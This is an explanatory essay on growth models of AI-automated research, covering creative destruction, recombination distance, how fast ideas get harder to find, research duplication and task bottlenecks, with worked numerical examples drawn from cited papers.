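In the models so far, people do research whether or not it pays. The appendix by Aghion and colleagues instead has workers choose between a factory job at a known wage and research that might win them a monopoly. Each innovation raises productivity by a fixed percentage and earns its inventor monopoly profits until the next innovation displaces it, a process economists call creative destruction.

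Every innovation goes through two stages:

1. A new general technology arrives, such as a new type of electric motor. Nobody does research to find it. It emerges from experience with the previous one, and AI makes it emerge sooner.
2. Human researchers look for a product that puts the technology to use. The old monopolist keeps earning profits until they succeed.

The new monopolist is then safe for a while, because nobody can start work on a replacement until another general technology arrives. If machines deliver m general technologies a year, this safe period lasts 1/m years on average. If researchers succeed at a rate of h a year, their stage takes 1/h years. Growth is therefore

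g = ln q / (1/m + 1/h)

where q is the factor by which each innovation multiplies productivity.

If a superintelligent AI makes the first stage instant but does not speed up the second, the safe period disappears and every innovator faces competition from the first day. Aghion and colleagues conclude that human research then stops being profitable. Everyone goes to work in the factories, h falls to zero, the second stage takes forever, and growth tends to zero.

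They add two qualifications. If machines can do the second stage too, growth can explode as before. And if speeding up the first stage costs money, nobody will pay for it once the human research that it feeds is disappearing, so AI never gets fast enough to end growth. (A footnote takes some of this back, since AI may become so cheap that the cost no longer matters.)

The conclusion doesn't follow from the equations, though it is suggestive. A monopolist loses the market only when human researchers find the next product, so if nobody did research, the monopoly would last forever and research would become very attractive again. As the first stage becomes instant, the equations reduce to the ordinary one-stage model, in which people do research and the economy grows.

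For example, suppose that each innovation raises productivity by 20 percent, the interest rate is 5 percent, and output rises with the square root of factory labour. If everyone did research, they would make a discovery every four years on average. The model then gives:

| Average wait for a new general technology | Workers in research during the second stage | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 82% | 1.2% |
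| 1 year | 51% | 2.0% |
| 5 weeks | 46% | 2.1% |
| None | 45% | 2.1% |

AI discourages research here, and the number of researchers falls by almost half. But growth still rises because the wait for the first stage is shorter.

Imitation could more plausibly end growth. If machines could copy any product on the day it went on sale, its inventor would lose the monopoly even if no one else did research, and few people would bother to invent. Aghion and colleagues raise this danger elsewhere in the chapter.

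### How far to reach for an idea

Firms can also respond to faster competition by doing a different kind of research. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) let each firm choose how different the ideas it combines are (the recombination distance). For example, after the Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred pictures, scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening. Telescopes and medical screening are distant fields, and few people would have thought to combine ideas from them.

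In the model, distant combinations succeed less often but improve knowledge more when they do. They also open up new fields, which attract rivals who may soon displace the inventor. A firm extends its reach until the gain from going slightly further equals the cost:

extra gain = extra difficulty + k × H/(r + H)

H is the number of innovations per year in the whole economy, and r is the interest rate. The last term is the loss from being displaced sooner, and k measures how strongly a more distant discovery speeds up the research that will replace it.

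AI makes every combination easier to find, especially distant ones, so the extra difficulty of finding distant combinations falls. But AI also helps competitors find combinations, and it makes research cheaper, so more firms enter and H rises. As a result, automation can first lengthen and then shorten the distance that firms choose.

In the baseline simulation, AI costs 0.2 times as much as labour for the same research work. An attempt at a new combination costs 45 percent (0.2^0.5) of what it would with people alone when half of the tasks are automated, and 20 percent when nearly all of them are. The relative price stays at 0.2 because the model assumes that AI's price rises in step with wages.

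Bazzichi and colleagues also run a second version, in which distant discoveries are worth more and attract more rivals, and in which firms get in each other's way less. Solving the equations for both versions gives these values (the first and last rows are limiting cases):

| Automated share of research tasks | Distance, baseline | Growth, baseline | Distance, second version | Growth, second version |
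|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.3% | 0.10 | 0.02% |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.6% | 0.15 | 0.09% |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.16% |
| 80% | 0.193 | 1.3% | 0.06 | 0.18% |
| 100% | 0.191 | 1.7% | 0.04 | 0.17% |

The baseline distance peaks when machines do about 80 percent of the tasks. From there to full automation, the extra difficulty falls by 0.05 and the displacement cost rises by 0.06. The second change is slightly larger, so the distance shrinks by about 1 percent, but growth keeps rising because innovations arrive more often.

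In the second version, the distance peaks when machines do only a quarter of the tasks, and then falls by about three-quarters. For a while, more frequent discoveries make up for smaller ones, so growth in Bazzichi and colleagues' simulations does not peak until around 70 percent of tasks are automated. Further automation lowers growth, but only slightly. With everything automated, growth is still about seven times as fast as with no automation.

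The reversal depends on parameters that are illustrative, not estimated. It disappears if distant discoveries open up no more opportunities than nearby ones. It also disappears if extra firms interfere with each other enough, because competition then speeds up less.

Shorter distances can accompany faster growth. If the cost of AI gradually falls to a tenth of the cost of labour, firms choose shorter distances than in the baseline, but growth is higher because many more firms enter. If AI instead becomes as expensive as labour, firms choose longer distances and growth slows.

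Firms in this model tend to be too cautious even without a reversal, because they ignore the benefit that later inventors get from a new field. Bazzichi and colleagues show that a somewhat longer distance would be better for society whenever a typical discovery improves knowledge by less than 172 percent, and in the baseline the improvement is only about 37 percent. They suggest that longer-lasting protection for inventors might encourage bolder research.

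All of this assumes that a discovery improves knowledge by the same percentage however much people already know. This is Romer's assumption, φ = 1, which Aghion and colleagues also make in their appendix. If ideas get harder to find, a shift towards smaller steps would probably lower the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate.

### Filling the gaps between known points

The economist Joshua Gans gets almost the reverse pattern in *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025). The paper treats questions as points along a line, where neighbouring questions have similar answers. For example, if doctors know how a drug works at 10 and 50 milligrams, AI can work out the effect of 30 milligrams but can't reliably predict the effect of 100.

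The model measures uncertainty about a question between two known points as

d(X − d)/X

where X is the width of the gap and d is the distance to the nearer point. At 30 milligrams this is 20 × 20/40, or 10. Outside the known range, uncertainty equals the distance to the last known point, so at 100 milligrams it is 50. AI removes the uncertainty inside a gap, provided the gap isn't too wide for it.

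Scientists earn more when their discoveries help other people make better decisions. This gives them a reason to place each discovery where AI can fill in the space between it and what people already know. How far away that is depends on how good AI is:

- If AI can bridge only narrow gaps, scientists ignore it and work as before.
- If it can bridge somewhat wider gaps, scientists may pull back from more ambitious projects to stay within its range. Gans calls this "working to the AI".
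- If it can bridge very wide gaps, scientists become more ambitious than they would be without it, and each discovery becomes a stepping stone at the edge of AI's range.

In Gans's model, better AI first makes research more cautious and then bolder, whereas in the model by Bazzichi and colleagues the order is reversed. Gans mostly considers AI that helps people apply knowledge, and his scientists hold back because AI can't yet help people apply more ambitious discoveries. In the other model, firms use AI to invent, and they hold back because rivals will soon follow them.

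In *Growth in AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) considers what this means for growth. According to the summary by Bazzichi and colleagues, modest AI can raise growth when ideas are getting harder to find. AI with a very wide range leads scientists to spread out, which leaves knowledge thin. Growth can then slow, even though AI directly makes people more productive. A monopoly in AI could therefore be good for society, because high prices would limit AI's use and prevent too much exploration.

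Bold research can slow growth in this model, whereas Bazzichi and colleagues see the danger in timid research. Both results depend on assumptions about how much later inventors gain from a new field compared with a well-understood old one. Gans also assumes that AI can only fill gaps. That described many tools reasonably well in 2025, but it already looks too strict for mathematics, where AI now proves new theorems.

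Research can even become less productive while growth speeds up. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) model AI as condensing existing knowledge, which people then turn into new ideas. Too much material overwhelms them, but AI can also filter out something useful. In a middle range called the "AI trap", faster progress in AI makes each researcher less productive, but long-run growth still rises because more people move into research.

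### What scientists have done with AI so far

The best-known evidence that AI narrows research comes from Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), who analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Bazzichi and colleagues report that scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent. Oettl adds that adopters received 4.8 times as many citations and that scientists engaged 22 percent less with follow-on work.

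The threefold gap probably overstates what AI does for a given scientist, since productive people may adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing isn't good evidence for the mechanism that Bazzichi and colleagues propose. Most academic scientists don't earn monopoly profits, so they have little reason to fear displacement of that kind. A simpler explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful, and scientists choose topics where their tools work. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

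The range of topics is also different from recombination distance. Scientists could crowd into fewer fields and still combine very different ideas within them.

Hill and Stein (2026) found a shift in the other direction after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Bazzichi and colleagues report that basic research increased on proteins with previously unknown structures, relative to those with known structures. This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect because AlphaFold2 added much more information about the first group than about the second.

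The two findings are compatible. A tool that needs a lot of data draws researchers towards well-studied topics, while a tool that supplies missing data, as AlphaFold2 effectively did, draws them towards neglected ones. AlphaFold2 also fits Gans's account of AI fairly well, since Gans describes it as filling in between known protein structures. The study therefore shows researchers moving into gaps, which may not mean that they are reaching further beyond what is known.

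Evidence from companies is closer to the setting of the models, because companies do depend on profits. Lou and Wu (2021), whom Bazzichi and colleagues cite, found that AI helped drug development most for drugs of medium novelty. That looks more like Gans's moderate AI than a tool for finding ideas far from existing knowledge, although the study predates today's systems.

Distant leaps may not be worthwhile. Fleming (2001) found that inventions from unfamiliar combinations were less useful on average, with more failures but also more breakthroughs. Kaplan and Vakili (2015) found that patents that started new topics tended to come from searching closely related knowledge, while broader combinations were associated with economic value. Bazzichi and colleagues discuss both studies and acknowledge that their own assumption about distance is a simplification.

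Some evidence also suggests that competition can cancel out better research. According to Mi and colleagues, Ando and colleagues (2025) found that research in American manufacturing had become more effective at producing ideas that raise productivity, and attributed the slowdown in productivity growth to stronger rivalry and faster obsolescence. AI that speeds up every firm's research at once could strengthen both forces, though the finding isn't about AI.

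## How fast ideas get harder to find

Growth speeds up much faster in Davidson and Halperin's model than in Jones and Tonetti's, partly because the models use different values for the difficulty parameter, 1 − φ. Davidson and Halperin use 1 for AI software and 0.2 for chips, while Jones and Tonetti use 3 for all research. The 0.2 and the 3 both go back to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020).

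### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

In their 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers behind it:

research productivity = (Ȧ/A) / S

In Romer's model, research productivity never changes. If φ is below 1, research productivity falls by 1 − φ percent whenever the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. The difficulty parameter, 1 − φ, is therefore the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the stock of ideas grows.

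Chips are the best-known example. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. To measure research, Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average pay of highly educated workers. (Dividing by pay keeps a general rise in salaries from looking like more research.) By 2014 the industry was buying 18 times as much research as in 1971 and still getting 35 percent a year. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, so

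1 − φ = 6.8/35 ≈ 0.2

Research productivity fell 18-fold while chips became about 3 million times as dense. The fall is small by comparison, which is why that figure is lower than such a steep fall might suggest. Research productivity fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast, not because chips are unusually hard to improve.

In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. Dividing that rate by TFP growth of about 1.5 percent a year gives a difficulty parameter above 3. The estimate was 3.4 in the draft and 3.1 in the published version, and the published figure implies φ = −2.1.

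Most of the other technologies that Bloom and colleagues studied look more like the whole economy than like chips:

| What improves | Yearly change in research productivity | Difficulty parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Sales of listed companies, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| Cotton yields | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Wheat yields | −6.1% to −3.3% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
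| Corn yields | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 |

The ranges for crops reflect two ways of counting agricultural research, and the chip figure also depends on which research is counted. Counting a firm's research only in proportion to its semiconductor patents gives an 8-fold rise in research effort and a difficulty parameter of 0.14. The same measure for Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and a parameter of 0.39.

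A larger problem for the explosion models is that Bloom and colleagues measure transistors per chip, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much research a chip can run. If doubling the number of transistors made a chip only 41 percent more useful, usefulness would have grown half as fast as density, and the difficulty parameter would be 0.4. Automated hardware research would then contribute half as much to Davidson and Halperin's explosion condition, which might help explain why their thresholds seem too low.

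### Software, where small differences matter most

Estimates for AI software use the same comparison, but with a much shorter record. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which efficiency triples each year, which gives a difficulty parameter of 1. If efficiency only doubled each year, the parameter would be 1.6. Chan and colleagues cite returns to research that correspond to parameters between 0.5 and 0.8.

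A software loop running on a fixed supply of chips produces explosive growth only if the parameter is below 1, and some of these estimates are below 1 while others are above it.

Estimates of the difficulty parameter depend partly on what counts as research input. Suppose that each year the number of AI researchers grows by 50 percent, computing power for experiments grows fourfold, and efficiency triples. The parameter is then 0.4 if only researchers count as input and 1.3 if only computing power does. The right value depends on how well researchers can make up for scarce computing power, which is hard to infer when both have been growing at once.

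AI software is also a young field. In some of Bloom and colleagues' cancer data, research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. They suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find at first and harder later. If AI software is still in that early phase, today's estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find will be too low for the period in which machines would be doing the research.

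### Did ideas or growth become harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Under their definition, ideas could appear harder to find even if laboratories work as well as ever, because something else is holding growth back.

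Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) count patents instead in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. According to Jerry Coughter's article for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, their data link Census Bureau business records to patents and R&D spending from 1977 to 2021. They can therefore study how research leads to patents separately from how patents lead to growth.

The links from R&D to patents and from patents to productivity growth don't seem to have weakened. Firms get more patents per unit of R&D than they used to, and firms whose patents grow faster still tend to see faster growth in labour productivity. But the productivity growth that patents don't account for has declined.

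Ando and colleagues found faster obsolescence in American manufacturing, which suggests a similar conclusion. Their data cover 1976 to 2018, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025). Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* puts the critics' view more simply: ideas may just be harder to sell.

These findings challenge the claim that researchers are running out of discoveries more strongly than they challenge the estimate of 3.1. Patents vary enormously in importance, and firms can patent more without inventing more. The steady link between patents and productivity partly answers that objection, but a firm can also raise its sales per worker by taking customers from a rival, which adds little to the overall economy. Similarly, when a rival's better product makes an older one obsolete, the older product's inventor loses even though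 technology has improved.

The slowdown in growth also has a limited effect on the estimate. It accounts for less than a factor of 2 in the 41-fold fall, and the 23-fold rise in research effort accounts for the rest. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, so even if TFP growth had stayed at 2 percent a year throughout, the difficulty parameter would still be 4.3/2, or about 2.2. To explain the remaining difficulty, the critics need a force that kept getting worse for seventy years, roughly as fast as research expanded.

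If they are nonetheless right, machines would find more ideas than φ = −2.1 implies. But whatever keeps human ideas from raising growth might also limit the effect of the machines' ideas. In that case, 3.1 would still be a decent guide to how much growth extra research produces, even though it would be a poor measure of how hard discovery is.

### What a difficulty of 3.1 implies

The formulas of Aghion and colleagues show how much depends on this number. Let machines do all research (κ = 1) and a third of the tasks in making goods (α = 1/3), and let 1 percent more ideas raise output by 1 percent before any extra investment (η = 1). With φ at −2.1, the strength of the feedback loop is

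γ = [1/(1 − 1/3)] × [1/3.1] ≈ 0.48

By this calculation, automating all research does not make growth explode. An initial 1 percent gain in ideas leads to further but ever smaller gains, for a total of about 1.9 percent.

Growth would explode if 1/(1 − α) were above 3.1, which means that machines would also have to do more than about 68 percent of goods production. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at the same figure but take it as support for an explosion, because they are considering AI that can replace people in most or all work, and 68 percent is not a demanding requirement for such AI. So people who accept the 3.1 figure can still disagree about whether growth would explode, because they expect machines to take over different shares of ordinary production.

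The calculation is quite sensitive to the difficulty parameter:

| Difficulty parameter | Source | γ when α = 1/3 | Machines' share of goods production needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | Bloom and colleagues, draft | 0.44 | 71% |
| 3.1 | Bloom and colleagues, published | 0.48 | 68% |
| 2.2 | TFP growth held at 2% | 0.68 | 55% |
| 1.7 | Adjusted for falling average ability | 0.88 | 41% |
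| 1 | All research as easy as AI software | 1.5 | Any share |

The figure of 1.7 that Trammell and Korinek cite may count the decline in researchers' ability twice. Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure already accounts for this decline, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to R&D spending. Their argument holds only to the extent that pay reflects ability.

Gradual automation achieves less. Let machines take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, with σ at 0.5 and a population that grows by 1 percent a year, while people make all the goods. The formula for continuous automation gives (2% + 1%)/3.1, or 0.97 percent growth a year. But at a φ this low machines again become the scarce input, since capital would grow by only 1.97 percent a year against 3 percent for effective research labour. Research can then grow only as fast as capital does, and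 the steady growth rate is

gA = n/(−φ) = 1%/2.1 ≈ 0.48%

Without automation, the long-run growth rate would be n/(1 − φ), or 0.32 percent. Automating 0.24 percent of the remaining research tasks each year is enough to raise it to 0.48 percent. Automating faster than that doesn't raise it further, because the economy lacks the machines to make use of more automation.

These are rates for the very long run, and a large boost could come first. If research effort rose tenfold overnight and stayed at that level, TFP growth would jump from 1.5 to 15 percent a year. Ten years later, growth would have fallen below 3 percent, but technology would be about 75 percent more advanced than at the start, compared with 13 percent if research effort had not risen.

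A very negative φ might make innovation come in waves. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which part of the stock of knowledge becomes obsolete each period. When the stock is unusually large, new ideas are so hard to find that they no longer replace what is lost. The stock shrinks, discovery gets easier, and the economy overshoots in the other direction.

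The waves are probably a curiosity at φ = −2.1. In the simplest version, with a constant amount of research, they persist only if more than about 65 percent of knowledge becomes obsolete each period. Le Van and colleagues describe their more dramatic examples as a stress test, not an estimate.

### Long apprenticeships and emptier ponds

All of this assumes that research would be as hard for AI as it has been for people. AI might escape the burden of knowledge, which is the growing amount researchers must learn before they can contribute, but it might still face a shortage of easy discoveries. How well the assumption holds depends on how much of the difficulty comes from each.

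Benjamin Jones, Aghion's co-author, found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams, which is evidence for the burden of knowledge. An AI model also has to learn existing knowledge, but it can then be copied, and every copy starts with everything the original learned.

Samuel Kortum's 1997 model of exhaustion treats research as a search for techniques that beat the best one known. If every attempt is an independent draw from the same pool, the eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A machine can make attempts much faster, but its odds fall in the same way.

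How the 3.1 divides between the burden of knowledge and exhaustion matters a great deal. If each makes research harder in proportion to some power of A, their contributions add up. Suppose AI removes the burden completely and does nothing about exhaustion. With machines doing all research and a third of goods production, growth explodes if the remaining difficulty is below 1.5, so the burden would have to account for more than 1.6 of the 3.1, or slightly over half.

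Neither Bloom and colleagues nor Aghion and colleagues estimate how much of the growing difficulty comes from the exhaustion of ideas and how much from the amount researchers must learn. The differences between technologies seem to favour exhaustion, since chip engineering surely takes as much learning as corn breeding, yet the difficulty parameter for chips is far lower. This is weak evidence, because a 1% gain in chip density is not comparable to a 1% gain in corn yield.

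Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position. If this explains much of the decline in research productivity, AI could worsen the decline by making defensive research cheaper.

### When researchers get in each other's way

Doubling the number of researchers may also fail to double the flow of ideas, because some of them will duplicate each other's work. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho use an equation that separates this problem from growing difficulty. Apart from a constant, and with d for the difficulty parameter, it is

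Ȧ/A = S^λ / A^d

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.75, they produce 1.7 times as many.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because they expect less duplication when research expands gradually than when it doubles within a year, and partly because economists don't agree on the value of λ. In their data the choice hardly matters for long-run growth. Only the ratio λ/d can be estimated from steady growth, so lowering λ to 0.75 also lowers the estimate of d from 3.1 to 2.3 and leaves γ at 0.48.

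The choice of λ matters much more for speed. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be worst when the number of researchers multiplies very suddenly, as it could with AI. With λ at 0.75, a tenfold increase in research effort would raise TFP growth from 1.5 to 8.4 percent, compared with 15 percent if λ were 1.

With enough researchers, progress can become arbitrarily fast even if λ is low. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, and some of those steps have to wait for others. In AI research, some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, and even a million AI researchers would have to divide up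 the work and learn from each other's results.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research an economy can use at once. Better tools raise the ceiling. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and Anthropic's agent teams let one project use more computing power. Whether growth explodes then depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

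A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Take a software loop with a difficulty parameter of 0.5 and efficiency that triples each year to begin with. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of machine researchers, but the ceiling may keep some of them from being useful:

| Useful research after efficiency doubles | Growth rate after efficiency doubles | Time to a singularity |
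|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 41% higher | 1.8 years |
| 1.7 times | 19% higher | 3.6 years |
| 1.4 times | Unchanged | Never |

The past record of AI software can't show which row applies. Trammell thinks the number of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so the ceiling would have had little effect on the data. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and notes that machines have some advantages in working together. For example, they can share code and experiment logs without any training, so switching from human to machine researchers might suddenly raise the ceiling a great deal.

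For now, copies of the same model also share the same blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some point, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then measure how many more agents can usefully contribute when they have better coordination tools.

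## Whether machines can take over every research task

Machines can make up for ideas getting harder to find only if they can do the research. Some tasks, such as deciding which problems matter or persuading patients to join a trial, may need people for a long time. How much those tasks limit overall research progress depends on how many remain and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

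Take a project with ten equally important tasks and σ at 0.5. Machines speed up nine of the tasks by a factor x, while people do the tenth as before. Output then rises by a factor of

1/(0.9/x + 0.1)

If machines do the nine tasks 10 times as fast, output rises 5.3-fold. At 100 times the speed it rises 9.2-fold, and at infinite speed 10-fold. (If everyone who used to work on the nine tasks could help with the tenth, the limit would be 100-fold.)

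The limit varies enormously with σ, even if nobody changes jobs:

| Tasks that machines do infinitely fast | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

All three values of σ are below 1, so the remaining human tasks limit research in every case. But how soon the limit matters depends on the value of σ. A limit of 1,000 times might not matter for decades, while a limit of 2.7 times would matter almost at once.

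### What the economy-wide estimates measure

Most evidence on σ comes from how firms in general choose between machines and workers. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity appears to be 0.5. *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2019) collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias and two common problems of method.

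Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, used data on 61 American industries from 1987 to 2021 and found an elasticity of about 0.5. Jones and Tonetti cite the result as 0.4 to 0.5.

Technology changes at the same time as prices, which complicates all such estimates. In Young's data, capital per worker grew by 1.7 percent a year, while wages grew by 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of capital. These figures fit an elasticity of 0.5 if the productivity of labour grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than that of capital, but they fit an elasticity of 1.5 equally well if the productivity of capital grew 0.7 points a year faster than that of labour. To choose between such explanations, Young assumes that unexpected changes in the two productivities are unrelated, an assumption he calls "heroic".

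Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ. When wages rise, firms do more of the tasks that machines already perform, and they also automate new ones. Only the first response reflects how well one task substitutes for another, but the estimates include both. This is a good reason to think that σ is well below 1 in the economy as a whole. But research is a small part of the economy, and σ could be different there.

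### Researchers and their equipment

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital and research labour, using American data from 1968 to 2019 and measuring new ideas by patent applications.

An earlier version of the paper, *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, reports that between 1968 and 2014 patent applications grew by 3.2 percent a year, almost as fast as research capital at 3.4 percent, while research labour grew by 2.1 percent. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a shortage of equipment has held research back, and that finding new ideas takes better laboratories and not just more researchers.

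If that is right, AI researchers would soon run short of equipment too. Suppose labour and equipment each account for half of research costs. An unlimited supply of researchers using today's equipment would raise research output 5-fold at σ = 0.7 and 16-fold at σ = 0.8.

Both measures behind the estimate are rough. The labour figures count everyone in certain occupations, including dentists and pharmacists. The capital figures add up past investment in research and development, which national accounts value at cost, including researchers' pay. Some of the "capital" is therefore past labour, so the estimate applies only loosely to equipment such as microscopes and computers.

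### Computing power in AI research

In AI research the main equipment is computing power, which is easier to measure. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity between computing power and labour in two ways, and got 2.58 from one and −0.10 from the other. (A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

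At 2.58, extra AI researchers could easily make up for a fixed supply of chips. At zero, they would achieve nothing without more chips.

The first method counts raw computing power as an input to research, while the second counts experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth of its earlier level, wages stay the same, and a company hires 10 times as many people and uses 4,000 times as much computing power for both research and training.

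| | Raw computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | A tenth | 400 times as high |
| Units per worker | 400 times as many | A tenth |
| Implied elasticity | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Computing power looks like a good substitute for labour by the first measure, because the company bought far more of it as it became cheaper. Experiments became 400 times as expensive by the second measure, but the company cut the number per worker only to a tenth of its earlier level, apparently because it couldn't do without them.

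The second estimate has a serious flaw because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but if raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer.

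So neither number deserves much weight, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing bottlenecks as mixed. Much depends on how far small experiments can replace large ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives the same information, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one. But a one-time gain doesn't remove the bottleneck. To do that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

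Better algorithms don't help by themselves when research needs near-frontier experiments. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a more capable model, which the next experiments have to match. With σ below 1 and a fixed supply of chips, Whitfill and Wu find that software progress explodes only if φ is above 1. With φ above 1, even a constant number of human researchers would cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

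Training data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides, including an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

### What unlimited intelligence would be worth

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster a research team could progress on a fixed budget. In his main examples, σ is 0.5, and machines do half of the tasks and receive a third of the budget. The team can move money between tasks as machines improve.

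| What changes | Progress per dollar |
|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely good at half of the present machine tasks | 1.44 times |
| Machines become infinitely good at all their present tasks | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over every human task but get no better | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over a quarter of human tasks and become infinitely good | 4 times |
| Machines take over 90% of human tasks and become infinitely good | 225 times |

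In the first row, equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators does the other machine tasks, and it doesn't improve just because AI does. In the second row, only people's tasks still cost anything. They take two-thirds of the budget at the start, so the limit is 1/(2/3)², or 2.25. If people keep only a tenth of their tasks, the limit rises to 1/(0.1 × 2/3)², or 225.

Benjamin Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the acceleration that came with the Industrial Revolution. In the same example, this takes:

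| Human tasks that machines take over | How much better machines must become |
|---|---|
| 50% | Impossible |
| 60% | About 120 times |
| 80% | 11 times |
| 100% | 4.4 times |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Benjamin Jones calculates that even an endless supply of such geniuses wouldn't make research ten times as fast if people had to keep more than about half of their present tasks. Once machines can do more than about half of the tasks, taking over more of them greatly reduces how good the machines need to be to reach that speed.

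His value for σ comes from a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019, which estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Every field had a σ below 1, and the median was about 0.5. But the study measured how well strong colleagues make up for weak ones, which may be a poor guide to how well fast calculation by machines makes up for slow experiments.

He also notes that computers do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced as dramatically, which suggests that other tasks hold it back. But arithmetic may never have been a large part of economics, which weakens this argument. If it made up 1 percent of the work, speeding it up a billionfold would raise output by only 23 percent even at σ = 1. AI affects a much larger share of research tasks, so it should provide a better test.

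### The race between automation and bottlenecks

In Davidson and Halperin's extension to σ below 1, further progress takes more research as technology improves, but machines also take over more of the tasks that hold research back. If automation advances fast enough, growth can explode even though people must still do some tasks at every stage.

The condition is easiest to see in the set-up of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which covers AI research alone. When technology improves by 1 percent, each chip supplies η percent more AI research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. (This η is different from the one in the model by Aghion and colleagues.) With a fixed number of people and chips, and with output proportional to research effort, progress accelerates if

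η > 1 − φ and μ/(1 − σ) > 1 − φ

The first inequality means that the supply of machine research grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The second means that the effective labour of human researchers does too, rising by μ/(1 − σ) percent as their share of tasks shrinks. Both must hold because, when σ is below 1, the scarcer input determines the growth rate.

Take σ = 0.5 and a difficulty parameter of 0.5. Then μ must be above 0.25, so every doubling of software efficiency has to remove at least 16 percent of the remaining human tasks. If efficiency triples each year, machines must take over 24 percent of those tasks in a year just to keep progress from slowing. Other values give:

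| Remaining human tasks to automate each year | Difficulty 0.5 | Difficulty 0.8 | Difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 32% | 46% | 54% |
| σ = 0.5 | 24% | 36% | 42% |
| σ = 0.75 | 13% | 20% | 24% |

(The last column also needs η to be above 1, so that machine research keeps up.)

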